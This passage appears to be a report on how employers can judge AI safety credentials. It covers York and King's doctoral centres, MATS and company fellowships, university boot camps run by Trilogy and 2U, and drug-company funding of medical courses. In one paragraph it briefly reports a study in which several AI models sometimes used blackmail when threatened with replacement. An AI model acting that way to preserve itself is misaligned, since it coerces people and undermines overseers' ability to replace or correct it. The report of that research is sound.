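The Safe and Trusted AI centre (STAI CDT), which King's runs with Imperial College London, is about five years older than York's and already has graduates. It specialises in symbolic AI, where programmers write explicit rules or models whose behaviour a computer can check. The centre reports more than £1 million in industry funding. Partners set problems for students, help run a group project and a hackathon, offer placements and sponsor research projects.

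A company can set the research problem before a student applies, as one of these sponsorships shows. For entry in 2024, STAI CDT's *Apply Now* advertised a studentship funded jointly by BT and a public research council. The student had to work on one listed project and would have the chance of a placement at BT. The expected stipend was £23,237 a year, £2,000 more than for the other places, whose applicants could propose their own projects. The centre advertised these terms, so an employer can at least see what BT was paying for.

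The centre also has an independent advisory board. STAI CDT's *People* lists nine members, mostly from universities and public bodies, and none from a sponsoring company. The board's role is to advise on the centre's direction and help create partnerships, not to approve individual projects.

STAI CDT's *Theses* lists ten people who passed their vivas, one in 2023, four in 2024 and five in 2025. Patrick Henriksen worked on verifying and repairing neural networks, and Francis Rhys Ward on defining and testing for deception in AI agents. Either thesis could interest an alignment laboratory. Anna Gausen's thesis on the transparency of social media algorithms is probably more useful to a regulator.

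Ten graduates is a small number for a centre that took its second group of students in 2020, although later groups were larger. It admitted 11 students that year (STAI CDT, *UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI Welcomes its Second Cohort*, 2020) and 20 in 2023 (STAI CDT, *UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI Welcomes its fifth cohort*, 2023). The centre does not appear to have published its completion rate or where its graduates work.

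STAI CDT's *Mackenzie Jorgensen on her internship* (2023) describes Jorgensen's six months at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, where she worked on demographic data and bias. Employers seem curious about the students. STAI CDT (2026) reports that more than 200 people from industry came to a showcase in June 2026, but it gives no figures for jobs or placements that followed.

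### Florida's certificates and capstone

The University of Florida's *Education* describes a shorter route, with three graduate certificates of three courses each, in the social effects of technology, safe AI, and AI governance. Together they form the core of a two-year master's degree that the university says it is still developing. The degree ends with a capstone project that students carry out with an industry partner.

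The capstone is part of the master's degree, so someone with only a certificate need not have worked with a company. Florida does not appear to have said who will choose the capstone problems, who will mark the projects, or how many people have completed a certificate. If the same company sets the problem and marks the project, an employer will have less assurance than York's external examiners provide. The company could still give a useful reference, because its staff would have seen the student at work.

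### Four years for 12 graduates

If York recruited as planned, about 36 students had started its four-year course by late 2026. The first full-time students should finish in 2028 and the last in about 2032. York and UKRI do not appear to have published an independent review of SAINTS or a count of its placements.

At full size, the centre will produce only about 12 graduates a year, while the UK government estimates that 12,500 people already work in AI assurance. The centre cannot train most of that workforce, but its graduates could develop the methods and standards that others learn in short courses like TAISE.

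A student who chose a problem in early 2025 may also find, after four years, that their thesis is about models nobody uses any more. York's focus on systems that keep changing reduces this risk somewhat, since a good method for deciding when to retest a system should outlast any particular model. But an employer that needs someone to test the newest models next month would learn more from an applicant's recent work than from the thesis.

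Employers can infer little about a graduate's skills from the title "PhD in Safe AI". York recruits lawyers, philosophers and sociologists as well as engineers, and gives a short programming course to those who need one, so a graduate may have done very little machine learning. They may not have done much alignment research either. Habli told the University of York that billionaires and politicians may eventually "get bored of the existential risk narrative", though the centre's reading list for applicants includes general papers on machine-learning safety. A laboratory worried about models escaping human control should read a graduate's thesis before assuming that they have worked on that problem.

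## Research fellowships with company mentors

AI safety fellowships pay people to spend a few months on a research project under an experienced mentor. Employers can later consider a fellow's research, the mentor's reference and the fellow's admission to a selective programme.

The best-known programme is MATS, which had trained more than 500 researchers by June 2026. It started at a university but is now independent.

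### From a Stanford trial to an independent programme

In late 2021 the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a group concerned with threats to humanity's survival, ran a trial of the ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme. SERI asked the teachers of an introductory AI safety course to recommend promising students, and then interviewed the students. Those it chose were paid to work ten hours a week for six weeks. They read from a list drawn up by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, then explained and extended a piece of research he had picked.

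Hubinger was the only mentor. He judged the results, decided who could go on to two months of research, supplied the list of problems for that research, and was also due to judge it. Under ISO/IEC 17024, a certification body could not normally combine these roles. SERI may have had little choice, since there were only 10 to 15 pieces to assess and the field had few senior researchers. Hubinger later led a team at Anthropic, and one former MATS fellow reported in 2024 that they were about to join it.

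Open Philanthropy recommended $195,000 in grants for an early round of MATS. It recommended $1.24 million for the fourth cohort, in 2023, and still described MATS as a collaboration with Stanford's initiative. MATS has since become a separate non-profit with its own board, and its initials now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security.

### How MATS selects fellows

The most detailed account of MATS's admissions is *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a website with no named author or publisher. It uses applicants' files and mentors' private ratings, which an outsider would be unlikely to have, and recommends changes to MATS's next selection round, so its author probably works for or with MATS. But the site is separate from MATS's own, and some of its conclusions contradict its tables, so its figures need checking against each other.

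According to the MATS page *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and 126 (5.7%) received offers. Language models screened the applications and scored them for research skills, technical ability and soft skills. Mentors then reviewed the 804 remaining applicants, invited many of them to a work test or interview, and ranked those they wanted. MATS forbids applicants to use language models in any part of the application unless a particular test allows it.

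An offer, like a place on Harvard's course, is some evidence of ability, but the selection is imprecise. In three earlier cohorts, applicants who did well on a standard coding test were more likely to get in, but among those admitted, test scores were almost unrelated to mentors' later ratings. One reason could be that nearly everyone admitted could code well enough, so the remaining differences didn't matter. All the application data together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three cohorts, though each figure is based on only 37 to 58 fellows.

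### Twelve weeks with a mentor

The next MATS cohort starts on 19 January 2027 in Berkeley and London. Under the current terms, fellows work full time for 12 weeks and receive $1,600 a week, plus travel, housing, office space and weekday meals. They also get a computing budget, which was $12,000 each in summer 2026. That summer's mentors came from companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, from research institutes such as Redwood Research and METR, and from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

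A mentor should meet each fellow for at least an hour a week, or 12 hours over the whole programme. Most fellows also have weekly meetings with a research manager employed by MATS. Fellows write a research plan halfway through and present their results at the end. Those with a strong project and their mentor's endorsement can apply for a funded extension of six or 12 months, and about 80% of recent applicants have received one.

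MATS reports that in the winter of 2023–24, former fellows graded current fellows' research plans, with a median of 76 out of 100, and audiences scored their presentations, with a median of 86. Mentors thought that 77% of the 56 fellows they assessed could write a first-author paper for a leading conference, but they were judging people they had helped to train, on projects they had helped to shape. The main outside check comes later, if a fellow submits a paper to a conference with independent reviewers. Many don't, and the most common publication among MATS's early alumni was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where anyone can comment but posts don't need a referee's approval.

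### What universities still contribute

Universities educated nearly all of these fellows. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 40% of respondents had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 40% had a master's and 20% had a doctorate. Some mentors are also academics, and universities help to recruit fellows. The University of Chicago, for example, advertises the Anthropic Fellows Program to graduate students.

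Some fellows take what they learned back to a university. One was turning an idea from MATS into a doctoral project at Imperial College London, and another had persuaded an adviser to offer a course on AI safety. But one fellow's absence had strained relations with their doctoral supervisor, and the person joining Hubinger's team was pausing a PhD to do so.

The universities have lost control over the training. At York, academics choose the students, supervise them and arrange for an outside examiner to test them on four years of work. At MATS, the mentors do most of the choosing, and nobody has to examine the fellow at the end. MATS is in Berkeley but is not part of the University of California, Berkeley, and its fellows don't get student cards. Listing "MATS, Berkeley" on an application therefore doesn't show that the university assessed the applicant.

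### The OpenAI and Anthropic fellowships

AI companies also run their own fellowships. OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship on 6 April as a pilot for outside researchers. The first fellowship, now about halfway through, runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows have OpenAI mentors and can work remotely or at Constellation, a centre in Berkeley that houses AI safety researchers. They must produce something substantial, such as a paper, dataset or benchmark (a standard test for AI models).

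OpenAI says it values research ability, technical judgement and execution over particular credentials, and it invited applicants from social science and cybersecurity as well as computer science. People without a degree could apply, but all applicants had to name referees who would vouch for their work.

Anthropic planned its fellowship as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people in 2025, and aimed for each of them to be first or joint first author of a paper. By autumn 2026, more than 200 people had taken part and the fellowship had shortened to four months. Anthropic cares more about whether applicants can carry out research than about their credentials, and doesn't require a PhD, published papers or machine learning experience.

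| | MATS | OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Anthropic Fellows Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks, then a possible extension | Nearly 21 weeks | Four months |
| Pay | $1,600 a week, plus housing and travel | A monthly stipend; the announcement gives no amount | $3,850 a week in 2026 |
| Computing | $12,000 in summer 2026 | Credits for OpenAI's models and other support | About $15,000 a month |
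| Mentors | Staff of companies, institutes and government bodies | OpenAI staff | Anthropic staff |
| Access to company systems | Depends on the mentor | None to internal systems | Mostly public models and tools |
| Expected result | A research plan and a presentation | A paper, benchmark, dataset or similar | Public work, such as a paper |

At these rates, an Anthropic fellow costs the company roughly $65,000 in pay and $60,000 in computing over four months. York's public grant comes to about £160,000 per researcher over four years. Few universities could match the computing budget for someone so new to the field.

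In return, the company can assess possible recruits over an extended period. More than 35% of past fellows have joined Anthropic to work full time on AI safety, and more than 65% have published work from their fellowship. On an earlier job page, Anthropic wrote that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. The newer figure may be lower only because recent fellows have not had time to publish, or because Anthropic now counts published work rather than finished drafts.

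### The timing of OpenAI's announcement

OpenAI announced its fellowship a few hours after *The New Yorker* published an investigation of the company by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Farrow pointed out the timing on social media. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), Farrow and Marantz reported that OpenAI had dissolved two safety teams and no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in its American tax filings. OpenAI had also disbanded a third team, on "mission alignment", in February 2026.

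OpenAI could not have arranged mentors, an office and an application process in one morning, so it must have planned the fellowship before the article appeared. Reporters had already approached it with questions, so it may still have chosen the announcement date with the article in mind, but the timing alone doesn't show whether it did.

The more serious criticism is that fellows are a poor substitute for the teams OpenAI closed. An employee on a safety team can examine a model before release and may be able to argue for a delay. A fellow without access to internal systems can do neither. This affects how much credit OpenAI deserves for the programme, though it doesn't show whether a particular fellow does good research.

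### Where former fellows work

MATS has published more about its alumni than either company. In 2024, it surveyed people from its first four cohorts, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 78% worked on alignment, with 49% in a job or internship and 29% doing independent research. Independent research can be a well-funded project or a stopgap between jobs, so the 78% is not a job placement rate.

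A response rate of 46% implies that about 157 people had finished the programme. The true share working on alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if no non-respondents did, to 90%, if all of them did. For jobs and internships alone, the range is 22% to 76%. The true shares are probably below MATS's figures, because people who have left a field have less reason to answer surveys about it.

MATS later gave a figure of about 80%, which it explained in a June 2026 mailing as the share of pre-2025 alumni who work directly in AI safety or security. Leaving out recent fellows is sensible, since many are still on MATS-funded extensions. But MATS does not explain in the mailing how it found out where alumni worked or what it counted as safety.

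An outside analysis, Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, reached a similar result. Clay collected the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, 218 of them from MATS, and estimated that around 80% still worked in AI safety. He didn't formally define AI safety work and calls the result directional. His method also misses people who don't mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have moved to another field are more likely to omit it. Both estimates of 80% could be too high for this reason, so their agreement is less reassuring than it seems.

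A further survey, in the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, another page on the unsigned site, warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer and treats the results as an upper bound. Even so, its table of employers is hard to believe. Of 106 people, it puts about 101 at AI safety organisations and 86 at leading AI companies, so at least 81 must be in both groups. Either the table counts companies like Anthropic as safety organisations, or the data contain a mistake.

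In a table on the same page, alumni credited MATS most often with new skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), connections (24) and a reference from the mentor (21). This contradicts the page's conclusion that they mentioned connections and a stronger CV more often than skills, although the top two are too close to rank with confidence. The counts suggest that much of what fellows gain is help in getting noticed, which is valuable to them but doesn't make them better researchers.

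### What fellows would have done anyway

Even a perfect record of where alumni work would not show the training's effect. Suppose 80 of 100 fellows go on to work in AI safety. The fellowship changed ten careers if 70 of those 80 would have done so anyway, and 60 careers if only 20 would have, but the alumni figure is 80% in both cases.

Many MATS fellows would probably have entered the field anyway. They had applied to an AI safety programme, and mentors had picked them from a large pool. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with MATS's head, Ryan Kidd, reports that applicants in practice need some research to show to get in. (The podcast's host disclosed that MATS sponsors the show and that he has donated to MATS.) Kidd has also written that many rejected applicants are very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience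 in AI safety.

He argues that MATS mainly speeds people up, because without it junior researchers would apply for grants, move to a city with a research community and hope that a mentor answered their emails. That is plausible, and it would make the share of alumni working in the field a poor measure of MATS's value. A better measure would be how much sooner they did good work.

In 2024, MATS asked alumni how the programme had affected their publications. Of those who answered, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. "Possibly" is vague, and people are poor judges of what would have happened otherwise. Only 10% thought MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 8% that it had made the work much better. Some reported drawbacks, such as less time to improve their programming.

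The usual remedy is a comparison group. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, whose headline ends "nobody has run the study", an evaluation specialist from outside the field describes an audit of 17 programmes, including MATS. The specialist accepts that the programmes are young and in a hurry, but thinks they could compare past participants with similar people who did not take part, at little cost.

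MATS could get stronger evidence by holding a lottery among borderline applicants, as Harvard could have done for its course. Kidd has publicly set out the case for randomising admissions. One cohort would probably be too small to give a precise estimate. If MATS admitted 60 borderline applicants by lottery and rejected 60, and a year later 60% of those admitted and 40% of those rejected worked in AI safety, the estimated effect would be 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 38. Pooling three such cohorts would narrow the interval to between 10 and 30, and MATS now runs three cohorts a year.

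The MATS team that selects fellows and mentors also analyses the programme's impact. Kidd would prefer an independent team to do the analysis, and says he would fund an independent evaluator for AI safety programmes himself if he did not have an obvious conflict of interest.

### What hiring managers trust

Employers in the field seem to care more about references than about any of these statistics. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, non-profits, think tanks and government bodies. They told him that the best evidence, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications, was having worked with a candidate or hearing from a trusted colleague who had.

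Organisations with few senior researchers want to know how well a recruit works alone, because they don't have time to supervise new staff closely. A published paper may not show this, since a mentor could have supplied the idea, fixed the experiment and rewritten the draft. Coding agents make it even harder to judge a fellow's ability from a paper. A mentor who met the fellow every week can say which decisions were the fellow's own.

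A reference is useful only if the employer knows how the referee rates other people. The interviewees gave little weight to ordinary academic references because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". They wanted mentors to fill in a standard form on each fellow's research judgement, speed, communication and independence. But in the analysis of MATS's existing ratings, mentors who scored a fellow highly on one quality tended to do so on all, so four scores might contain little more information than one. An employer could learn more by asking how many fellows the mentor has supervised and how many were better than this one.

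Some interviewees thought three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision. Others proposed four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. A trial also tests candidates in the job itself, but people who are already employed or have children may be unable to spare a month.

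Teichman's report summarises impressions and does not count how many people held each view. MATS chose the organisations and benefits from the conclusion that fellowships are a crucial route into jobs. The report also records only what employers say they value, whereas field experiments on hiring can compare this with what employers do.

Relying on references disadvantages outsiders. A talented researcher in a city with no AI safety organisations may not know anyone whose recommendation employers would value. A demanding, well-supervised exam could help that person more than it would help a MATS fellow, if employers learned to trust it.

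A company fellowship complicates references in another way, because the mentor's employer gets the first chance to hire. Suppose that half of 100 fellows are excellent, and the company hires 35, of whom 30 are excellent. Of the 65 others, only 20 (31%) are excellent. An outside employer who knew this would be more cautious about a former fellow the company had not hired. But many fellows never wanted to stay, so it is fairer to ask applicants whether they received an offer, and to ask mentors whether they would have offered the applicant a job.

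### Who chooses the problems

Company mentors influence what fellows study. Anthropic's fellows work on questions that match the company's research priorities, and they choose and adapt projects pitched by its mentors. MATS has a group of Anthropic mentors who work in a similar way, though fellows can pitch ideas too. According to MATS, fellows who work with this group often go on to jobs at Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI.

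Company mentorship has not stopped fellows from publishing results that embarrass AI companies. In one Anthropic project, fellows placed 16 leading models in simulated offices and found that models from several companies, including Anthropic, sometimes used blackmail when threatened with replacement. But the project fits Anthropic's view that advanced models are dangerous and that companies like Anthropic should study them. A fellow who wanted to investigate whether Anthropic keeps its safety promises, or whether it should stop building larger models, would have more trouble finding a mentor there.

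These fellowships mostly don't offer experience in making a model safer in a real product without making it worse at following instructions or writing code. OpenAI gives its fellows no access to internal systems, and Anthropic's fellows mainly use open models and the same public services that a university could pay for. Defenders of the fellowships commonly argue that research on the most advanced systems needs the companies' cooperation. The interviews support this in part, since people outside the leading companies can't study how to make a real product safer in this way. Companies fill many of the jobs doing this product work from their existing engineering staff, and a fellowship is little evidence that someone could do one.

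Company mentors can share their knowledge of which problems matter inside the company, as Barak does at Harvard, and can offer a large computing budget. Working outside the company's systems also has an advantage, because other researchers can repeat experiments that used public models.

Mentors may influence fellows' careers more than their research topics. Three alumni of the first four MATS cohorts told the programme that they worked on making AI more capable. MATS reports that two of them were involved at Anthropic in pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its general abilities. Clay roughly estimates that 4.5% of the fellows in his data worked at leading AI companies outside the teams labelled as safety. These numbers are small, but they leave out fellows who joined a safety team and later moved within the company.

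MATS offers fellows a wider choice of mentors than a single company can, including some at policy institutes and government bodies. Most of its places still go to people interested in experiments on AI models. Of the 126 people offered places for summer 2026, 107 had applied to the empirical track and 17 to policy and strategy, with some applying to both. A regulator looking for someone to question companies' claims will therefore find fewer candidates with policy training, and should ask each one who proposed their project and whether the mentor's employer had a stake in the result.

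## Boot camps sold under university names

Trilogy Education, an American company that started in 2015, ran boot camps for the continuing education departments of Rutgers, Berkeley and dozens of other universities. These were short, intensive courses in job skills such as programming. Trilogy did most of the training under the universities' names, whereas a fellowship like MATS can leave universities out altogether. Students earned no academic credit but received a certificate in the university's name. Inside Higher Ed (2018) reported that some felt "blindsided" when they realised that Trilogy was running the course.

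Another company, 2U, bought Trilogy in 2019 and announced in December 2024 that it was ending the boot camps. The boot camps taught coding, data analysis and cybersecurity rather than AI safety, but they are a useful comparison because researchers and journalists obtained many of the contracts. Outsiders have rarely seen the contracts for AI safety courses.

### The contract at Riverside

The Century Foundation, a think tank that wants tighter regulation of these companies, used public records requests to get Trilogy's contract with the University of California, Riverside. Students paid $10,995, of which Trilogy kept 80%. From a typical class of 25, the university would receive about $55,000 and Trilogy about $220,000.

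Trilogy supplied the course materials and selected the instructors, and Riverside had the right to approve both. Trilogy also advertised the course under the university's brand, with the university's approval, and Riverside had to promote it on its website as it would its other non-credit courses. Their agreement let advertisements call Trilogy a "partner of or service provider to" the university, but not the main provider. This wording gave students the wrong idea of who would be teaching them, since Trilogy provided both the teachers and the materials.

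Riverside was also responsible for any approval the course needed from regulators or accreditors, which could spare Trilogy an inspection. California's regulator of private colleges told The Century Foundation that it oversees a boot camp if students sign their enrolment agreement with the company, but not if they sign with a public university. In that case, the university's own overseers have to check the boot camp's quality. But none of the six main regional accreditors monitored boot camps when The Hechinger Report asked them in 2023.

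The Century Foundation does not report who admitted Riverside's students, set the price or marked the work. Trilogy's contract with UCLA's extension school required the two to agree on the "optimal price point" and raise it as far as "market factors permit", so either side could block a price cut (Hamilton, Daniels and colleagues, 2022, *The Private Side of Public Universities*). Trilogy's chief executive, Dan Sommer, told Inside Higher Ed that admissions were highly selective, but the article gives no acceptance rate.

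Riverside's approval rights gave it more control than some universities had. A contract with Fullstack Academy, a competitor of Trilogy, barred California Polytechnic State University from "any control or direction" over how Fullstack's staff did their work. The aim may have been to keep the university from becoming the staff's legal employer, but the clause could also stop a professor from correcting a bad lesson. Riverside's rights offered protection only if it used them, so it would help to know how often it rejected an instructor.

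### Who had a reason to say no

If Riverside's staff doubted an instructor and cancelled a class of 25, the university would lose $55,000 and Trilogy four times as much. The investor Ryan Craig, whose firm had backed Trilogy's competitors, described continuing education departments as profit centres that operate fairly independently of their universities. Such a department gains from every extra student, but a bad course harms the whole university's reputation.

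Trilogy had less of its own reputation at stake because its name often appeared only in small print. The university's reputation attracted students, but it came mostly from other courses, with different teachers and admissions. An employer who had hired good Berkeley graduates might trust a Berkeley boot camp certificate, even though its holder had not been through Berkeley's degree admissions. Akerlof listed brand names among the remedies for hidden quality, but a brand is a poor guide to quality when one organisation owns it and another provides the service.

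Berkeley's share of about half could have been worth no more than Riverside's 20%, because Berkeley's was a share of the programme's net income. If a student paid $10,000 and Trilogy's expenses came to $6,000, half of the remainder would be $2,000, or 20% of the fee.

Some contracts also gave the university a strong interest in enrolling more students. At Worcester State University, the company Stack Education took 80% of the revenue from the first 45 students and 20% from the next 55. With a fee of $11,995, the university earned $2,399 from the 45th student and $9,596 from the 46th, which gave it a financial incentive to judge more applicants ready for the course.

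### Complaints and lawsuits

One student found a boot camp through the University of Oregon's website and received an email from a university address that did not mention 2U. She paid $11,995 and discovered a month into the course that 2U's Trilogy unit supplied all the instructors and materials, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the education technology newsletter On EdTech. Jonathan Hammond, who borrowed $10,000 for a University of New Hampshire boot camp, told The Hechinger Report that he had also enrolled without knowing who ran it. By then 2U had renamed the boot camps after edX, an online course provider it had bought. An edX spokesperson replied that the company trained its staff to say they were calling from the university "in partnership with edX".

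Hamilton and colleagues measured disclosure more systematically by searching public universities' websites for 138 partnerships, many of which did not involve boot camps. The universities clearly explained only four of the partnerships (3%) on their main online learning pages and did not mention 30 (22%) anywhere on their sites.

The most informative lawsuit concerned a different company, Simplilearn, which ran boot camps for the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). Elva Lopez, a former student, sued both in July 2023, alleging that they had presented a cybersecurity boot camp as Caltech's own and that one of her instructors had only recently graduated from it. Her lawyers at Student Defense announced in *Court Rules in Favor of Students Alleging They Were Misled by Caltech* (2024) that a judge had allowed the case to proceed. The parties settled before any court decided whether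 her allegations were true.

Republic Report's *Caltech Settlement Underscores Need for OPM Oversight in Higher Ed* (2025) describes the settlement, in which Caltech and Simplilearn agreed to pay more than 260 students a total of $400,000, an average of about 16% of their tuition. Advertisements had to disclose Simplilearn's role wherever space allowed, and Simplilearn's recruiters had to use company email addresses. Caltech also had to vet the curriculum, the teachers and the marketing, none of which it had vetted before.

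Reporters found similar problems in Caltech's other boot camps. No Caltech faculty taught in them, according to *Caltech Faces Backlash for Outsourced Online Bootcamps; Community Reacts* (2024), an article in the student newspaper, The California Tech. Raymond Sewer, who paid $9,000 for a cloud computing course, told The New York Times, in a story carried by West Hawaii Today (2024), that Caltech's involvement had convinced him the course was "legit".

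### What the government auditors found

American law forbids colleges that take federal student aid from paying recruiters according to how many students they enrol, because commissions encourage high-pressure selling. In 2011, Department of Education guidance allowed companies to take a share of tuition if recruiting was only one of several services they provided. The college still had to decide how many students to enrol, and individual recruiters could not earn bonuses for enrolments. The ban applies to boot camps too, although their students usually cannot get federal aid.

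*Education Needs to Strengthen Its Approach to Monitoring Colleges' Arrangements* (2022), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined how well the department enforced this ban against online programme managers, the companies that run online courses for colleges. At least 550 colleges used such companies, the report found. None of the 21 audits and reviews that had found violations of the ban since 2012 involved one of them.

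This is weak evidence that the companies obeyed the rules, because the department had checked few of their contracts and did not instruct auditors to ask about them. Two audit organisations told GAO that no college had informed them of a recruiting contract with such a company, and a third believed that colleges did their own online recruiting. Public information showed that all three had audited colleges with such contracts. No college had disclosed such an arrangement for a short course in a department review. GAO did not assess teaching quality.

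### Disputes over full degrees

2U's best-known dispute was over a degree rather than a boot camp. The University of Southern California (USC) charged more than $100,000 for an online master's in social work, and 2U took 60% of the tuition. Students could take out federal loans and so run up much larger debts than boot camp students, but they graduated with a USC degree.

Former students have accused USC of misrepresenting the programme, according to Higher Ed Dive. Others allege that USC and 2U advertised education degrees using inflated rankings. These allegations are little evidence of what boot camp students learned. USC later paid 2U $40 million to end nearly all their partnerships, according to a Wall Street Journal article excerpted by NYU.

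### Did the students get jobs?

Sommer told Inside Higher Ed that more than 90% of Trilogy's students graduated and that over 1,500 employers had hired them. But Trilogy did not publish figures on jobs or salaries, which he said could create "false expectations".

2U later worked with the polling company Gallup on a survey of boot camp students. Of those who replied, 17% had worked in science, technology, engineering or mathematics before the course and 48% did afterwards. They also reported median pay rises of $5,000 to $15,000. But The Hechinger Report points out that only about 4,000 of the 40,000 people surveyed replied. The increase in the share working in these fields across the whole group was probably somewhere between the 31 percentage points among those who replied and about three points, which is what it would be if the share among the others did not change.

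Even a complete survey would not show how many students would have changed careers anyway. Hammond became a web developer about six months after his boot camp, through a recruiter another student had helped him meet. He thought he could have done the job without the course. Andrew Rodriguez, who took a boot camp at the University of Central Florida, credited it with getting him out of the service industry and into web development.

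The University of Central Florida told The Hechinger Report that about half of those who finished its boot camps asked for career support, and that about 85% of that half found jobs. Those who found jobs were roughly 43% of everyone who finished. The figures do not show what kind of jobs they found.

### The case for outsourcing

The University of Texas at Austin had found strong local demand for coding skills but could not build and teach a course itself. Trilogy had a curriculum ready, could adapt it to local employers and offered help with job hunting. Officials at Texas, Berkeley and North Carolina told Inside Higher Ed that they were happy with students' results, but none shared data.

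The company also took on much of the cost and risk of starting a course. In return, it did not have to build a brand or rent classrooms, which EdSurge's *Trilogy Raises $50M to Bring Bootcamps to Universities Around the Globe* (2018) describes as a major difficulty for independent boot camps. This can be a fair exchange if students know about it. Rodriguez understood that the university did not run the whole course. He said its endorsement helped him trust the course, but such trust is justified only if the university has checked the teaching.

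Students still bear some of the risk if the company fails. Make School, which taught a computer science degree with Dominican University of California, closed in 2021 with 167 students enrolled. Dominican took over the programme, but only 40% of those students earned a degree there.

### How the business ended

According to the course review site Class Central, 2U paid $750 million for Trilogy, which ran the same AI boot camp under several universities' names. 2U filed for bankruptcy in July 2024, and that December its interim chief executive announced the end of the boot camps (Norden, 2024, *A New Chapter in Tech Training at 2U*). The company blamed cheaper courses, generative AI and weaker demand for entry-level technology workers. On EdTech's *Sometimes It's Better to Walk Away* notes that 2U closed the business rather than selling it, and says boot camps had also become "more toxic"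 because of lawsuits, poor student outcomes and the risk to universities' reputations.

Rutgers, Trilogy's first partner, gave its remaining students extra career support and planned a new format for 2025 (Rutgers, 2024). Columbia's engineering school agreed to offer 2U's replacement for the boot camps, a set of shorter certificates that includes one in applied AI. Caltech decided to end its work with Simplilearn in November 2025. Minnesota banned tuition-sharing deals at its public colleges in 2024, and a year later Ohio required colleges to disclose these companies on their websites.

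### Contract terms that show who is in control

The table compares terms from the Caltech settlement with clauses in contracts that The Century Foundation obtained, some of them for degrees.

| Question | Weaker university control | Stronger university control |
|---|---|---|
| Who oversees the teachers? | Cal Poly may not direct Fullstack's staff | Caltech must vet Simplilearn's teachers |
| Who can change the curriculum? | North Dakota must first consult Pearson | Riverside approves Trilogy's materials |
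| Who sets the price? | UCLA needs Trilogy's agreement | Florida refuses increases that only raise the company's profit at its expense |
| Who decides a programme's size and standards? | Kent State needs its contractor's consent for joint committee decisions | An academic director at the University of Illinois Chicago decides |
| What does the company earn? | A share of each student's fee | A fixed price, such as Nebraska's $35,000 per course |
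| How easily can the university leave? | Boise State must give two years' notice to stop a renewal | Louisiana State could leave with 30 days' notice |

Several of these examples come from a 2019 Century Foundation report, which On EdTech called more of a position paper than a study. The think tank may have picked the most alarming clauses, but universities were still willing to agree to them.

None of these clauses covers assessment, which matters most to an employer. A reassuring contract would have university staff set the pass mark and grade the work, and would not tie their pay or their department's budget to enrolment.

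Outsiders rarely get to read the contract behind a university boot camp. Ohio State University redacted its revenue split as a trade secret. In December 2023, the Chronicle of Higher Education had to file a records request with the University of Oregon to ask how many students had enrolled in and completed its boot camps (University of Oregon, 2023). Private universities, including Carnegie Mellon and Northeastern, do not have to answer such requests, so employers depend on what these two choose to publish about their AI courses.

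### Carnegie Mellon's AI security certificate

Carnegie Mellon scheduled its first Future of Secure AI course, a certificate programme for executives, for 10–13 November 2026. The announcement, *Information Networking Institute Launches Future of Secure AI Executive Education Certificate* (Lybrand, 2026), names the two leaders, both university staff, and three industry speakers with their companies. One of the speakers is also a Carnegie Mellon professor. Applicants could therefore see who would teach them, which the Oregon student could not.

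Lybrand does not mention a test, the price, or what participants must do to earn the certificate. Unless the university can point to an assessment, an employer should treat the certificate as a record of four days' attendance. The TAISE certificate, which Northeastern helped to develop, requires an exam, but the partners have not disclosed who wrote the questions. For an applicant with either certificate, an employer could ask who marked the applicant's work and whether that person also taught them.

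## Drug-company funding of doctors' continuing education

American doctors usually have to take continuing medical education to keep their licences, and drug companies pay for part of it. The Accreditation Council for Continuing Medical Education (ACCME) accredits the universities, hospitals, professional societies and education companies that run the courses, and its rules limit what a company's money can buy. Nobody has written similar rules for AI safety courses, although universities that accept an AI company's money, lecturers or models face many of the same problems.

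### Why drug companies paid

A drug company gains from a course if the doctors who take it then prescribe more of the company's drug. The clearest evidence that companies planned for this comes from a lawsuit. A former employee of Parke-Davis accused the company of promoting gabapentin, an epilepsy drug sold as Neurontin, for uses the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved. Doctors may prescribe a drug for unapproved uses, but its maker may not promote those uses. The case gave researchers about 8,000 pages of documents to review, according to HealthDay's *Review details drug companies reach*.

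*Narrative review* (Steinman et al., 2006) found that Parke-Davis had used accredited courses to promote its drug gabapentin. The company paid outside firms to organise the courses, often through "unrestricted educational grants". *Drug company documents, now on web, reveal hidden marketing campaign* (Tokar, 2006) reports that some of these firms also worked on its marketing strategy. By the end of the 1990s, nearly nine in ten gabapentin prescriptions were for unapproved uses. Warner-Lambert, the parent company, settled a case over the drug's promotion in 2004 and admitted that it had broken federal rules.

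Most of the documents came from the plaintiff, and three of the four researchers had been unpaid expert witnesses for that side. Parke-Davis also paid consultants and sponsored research, so nobody can say how many prescriptions resulted from the courses. But the documents are good evidence of what the company wanted the courses to achieve.

A grant can also improve the funder's reputation. *Promoting opioids, a story about how to influence medical science and opinions* describes a $2.5 million grant from the opioid maker Mallinckrodt for courses on managing the drugs' risks. The company's education manager hoped the courses would improve its standing with leading doctors and the FDA. Another goal was to "improve patient outcomes through education on higher doses".

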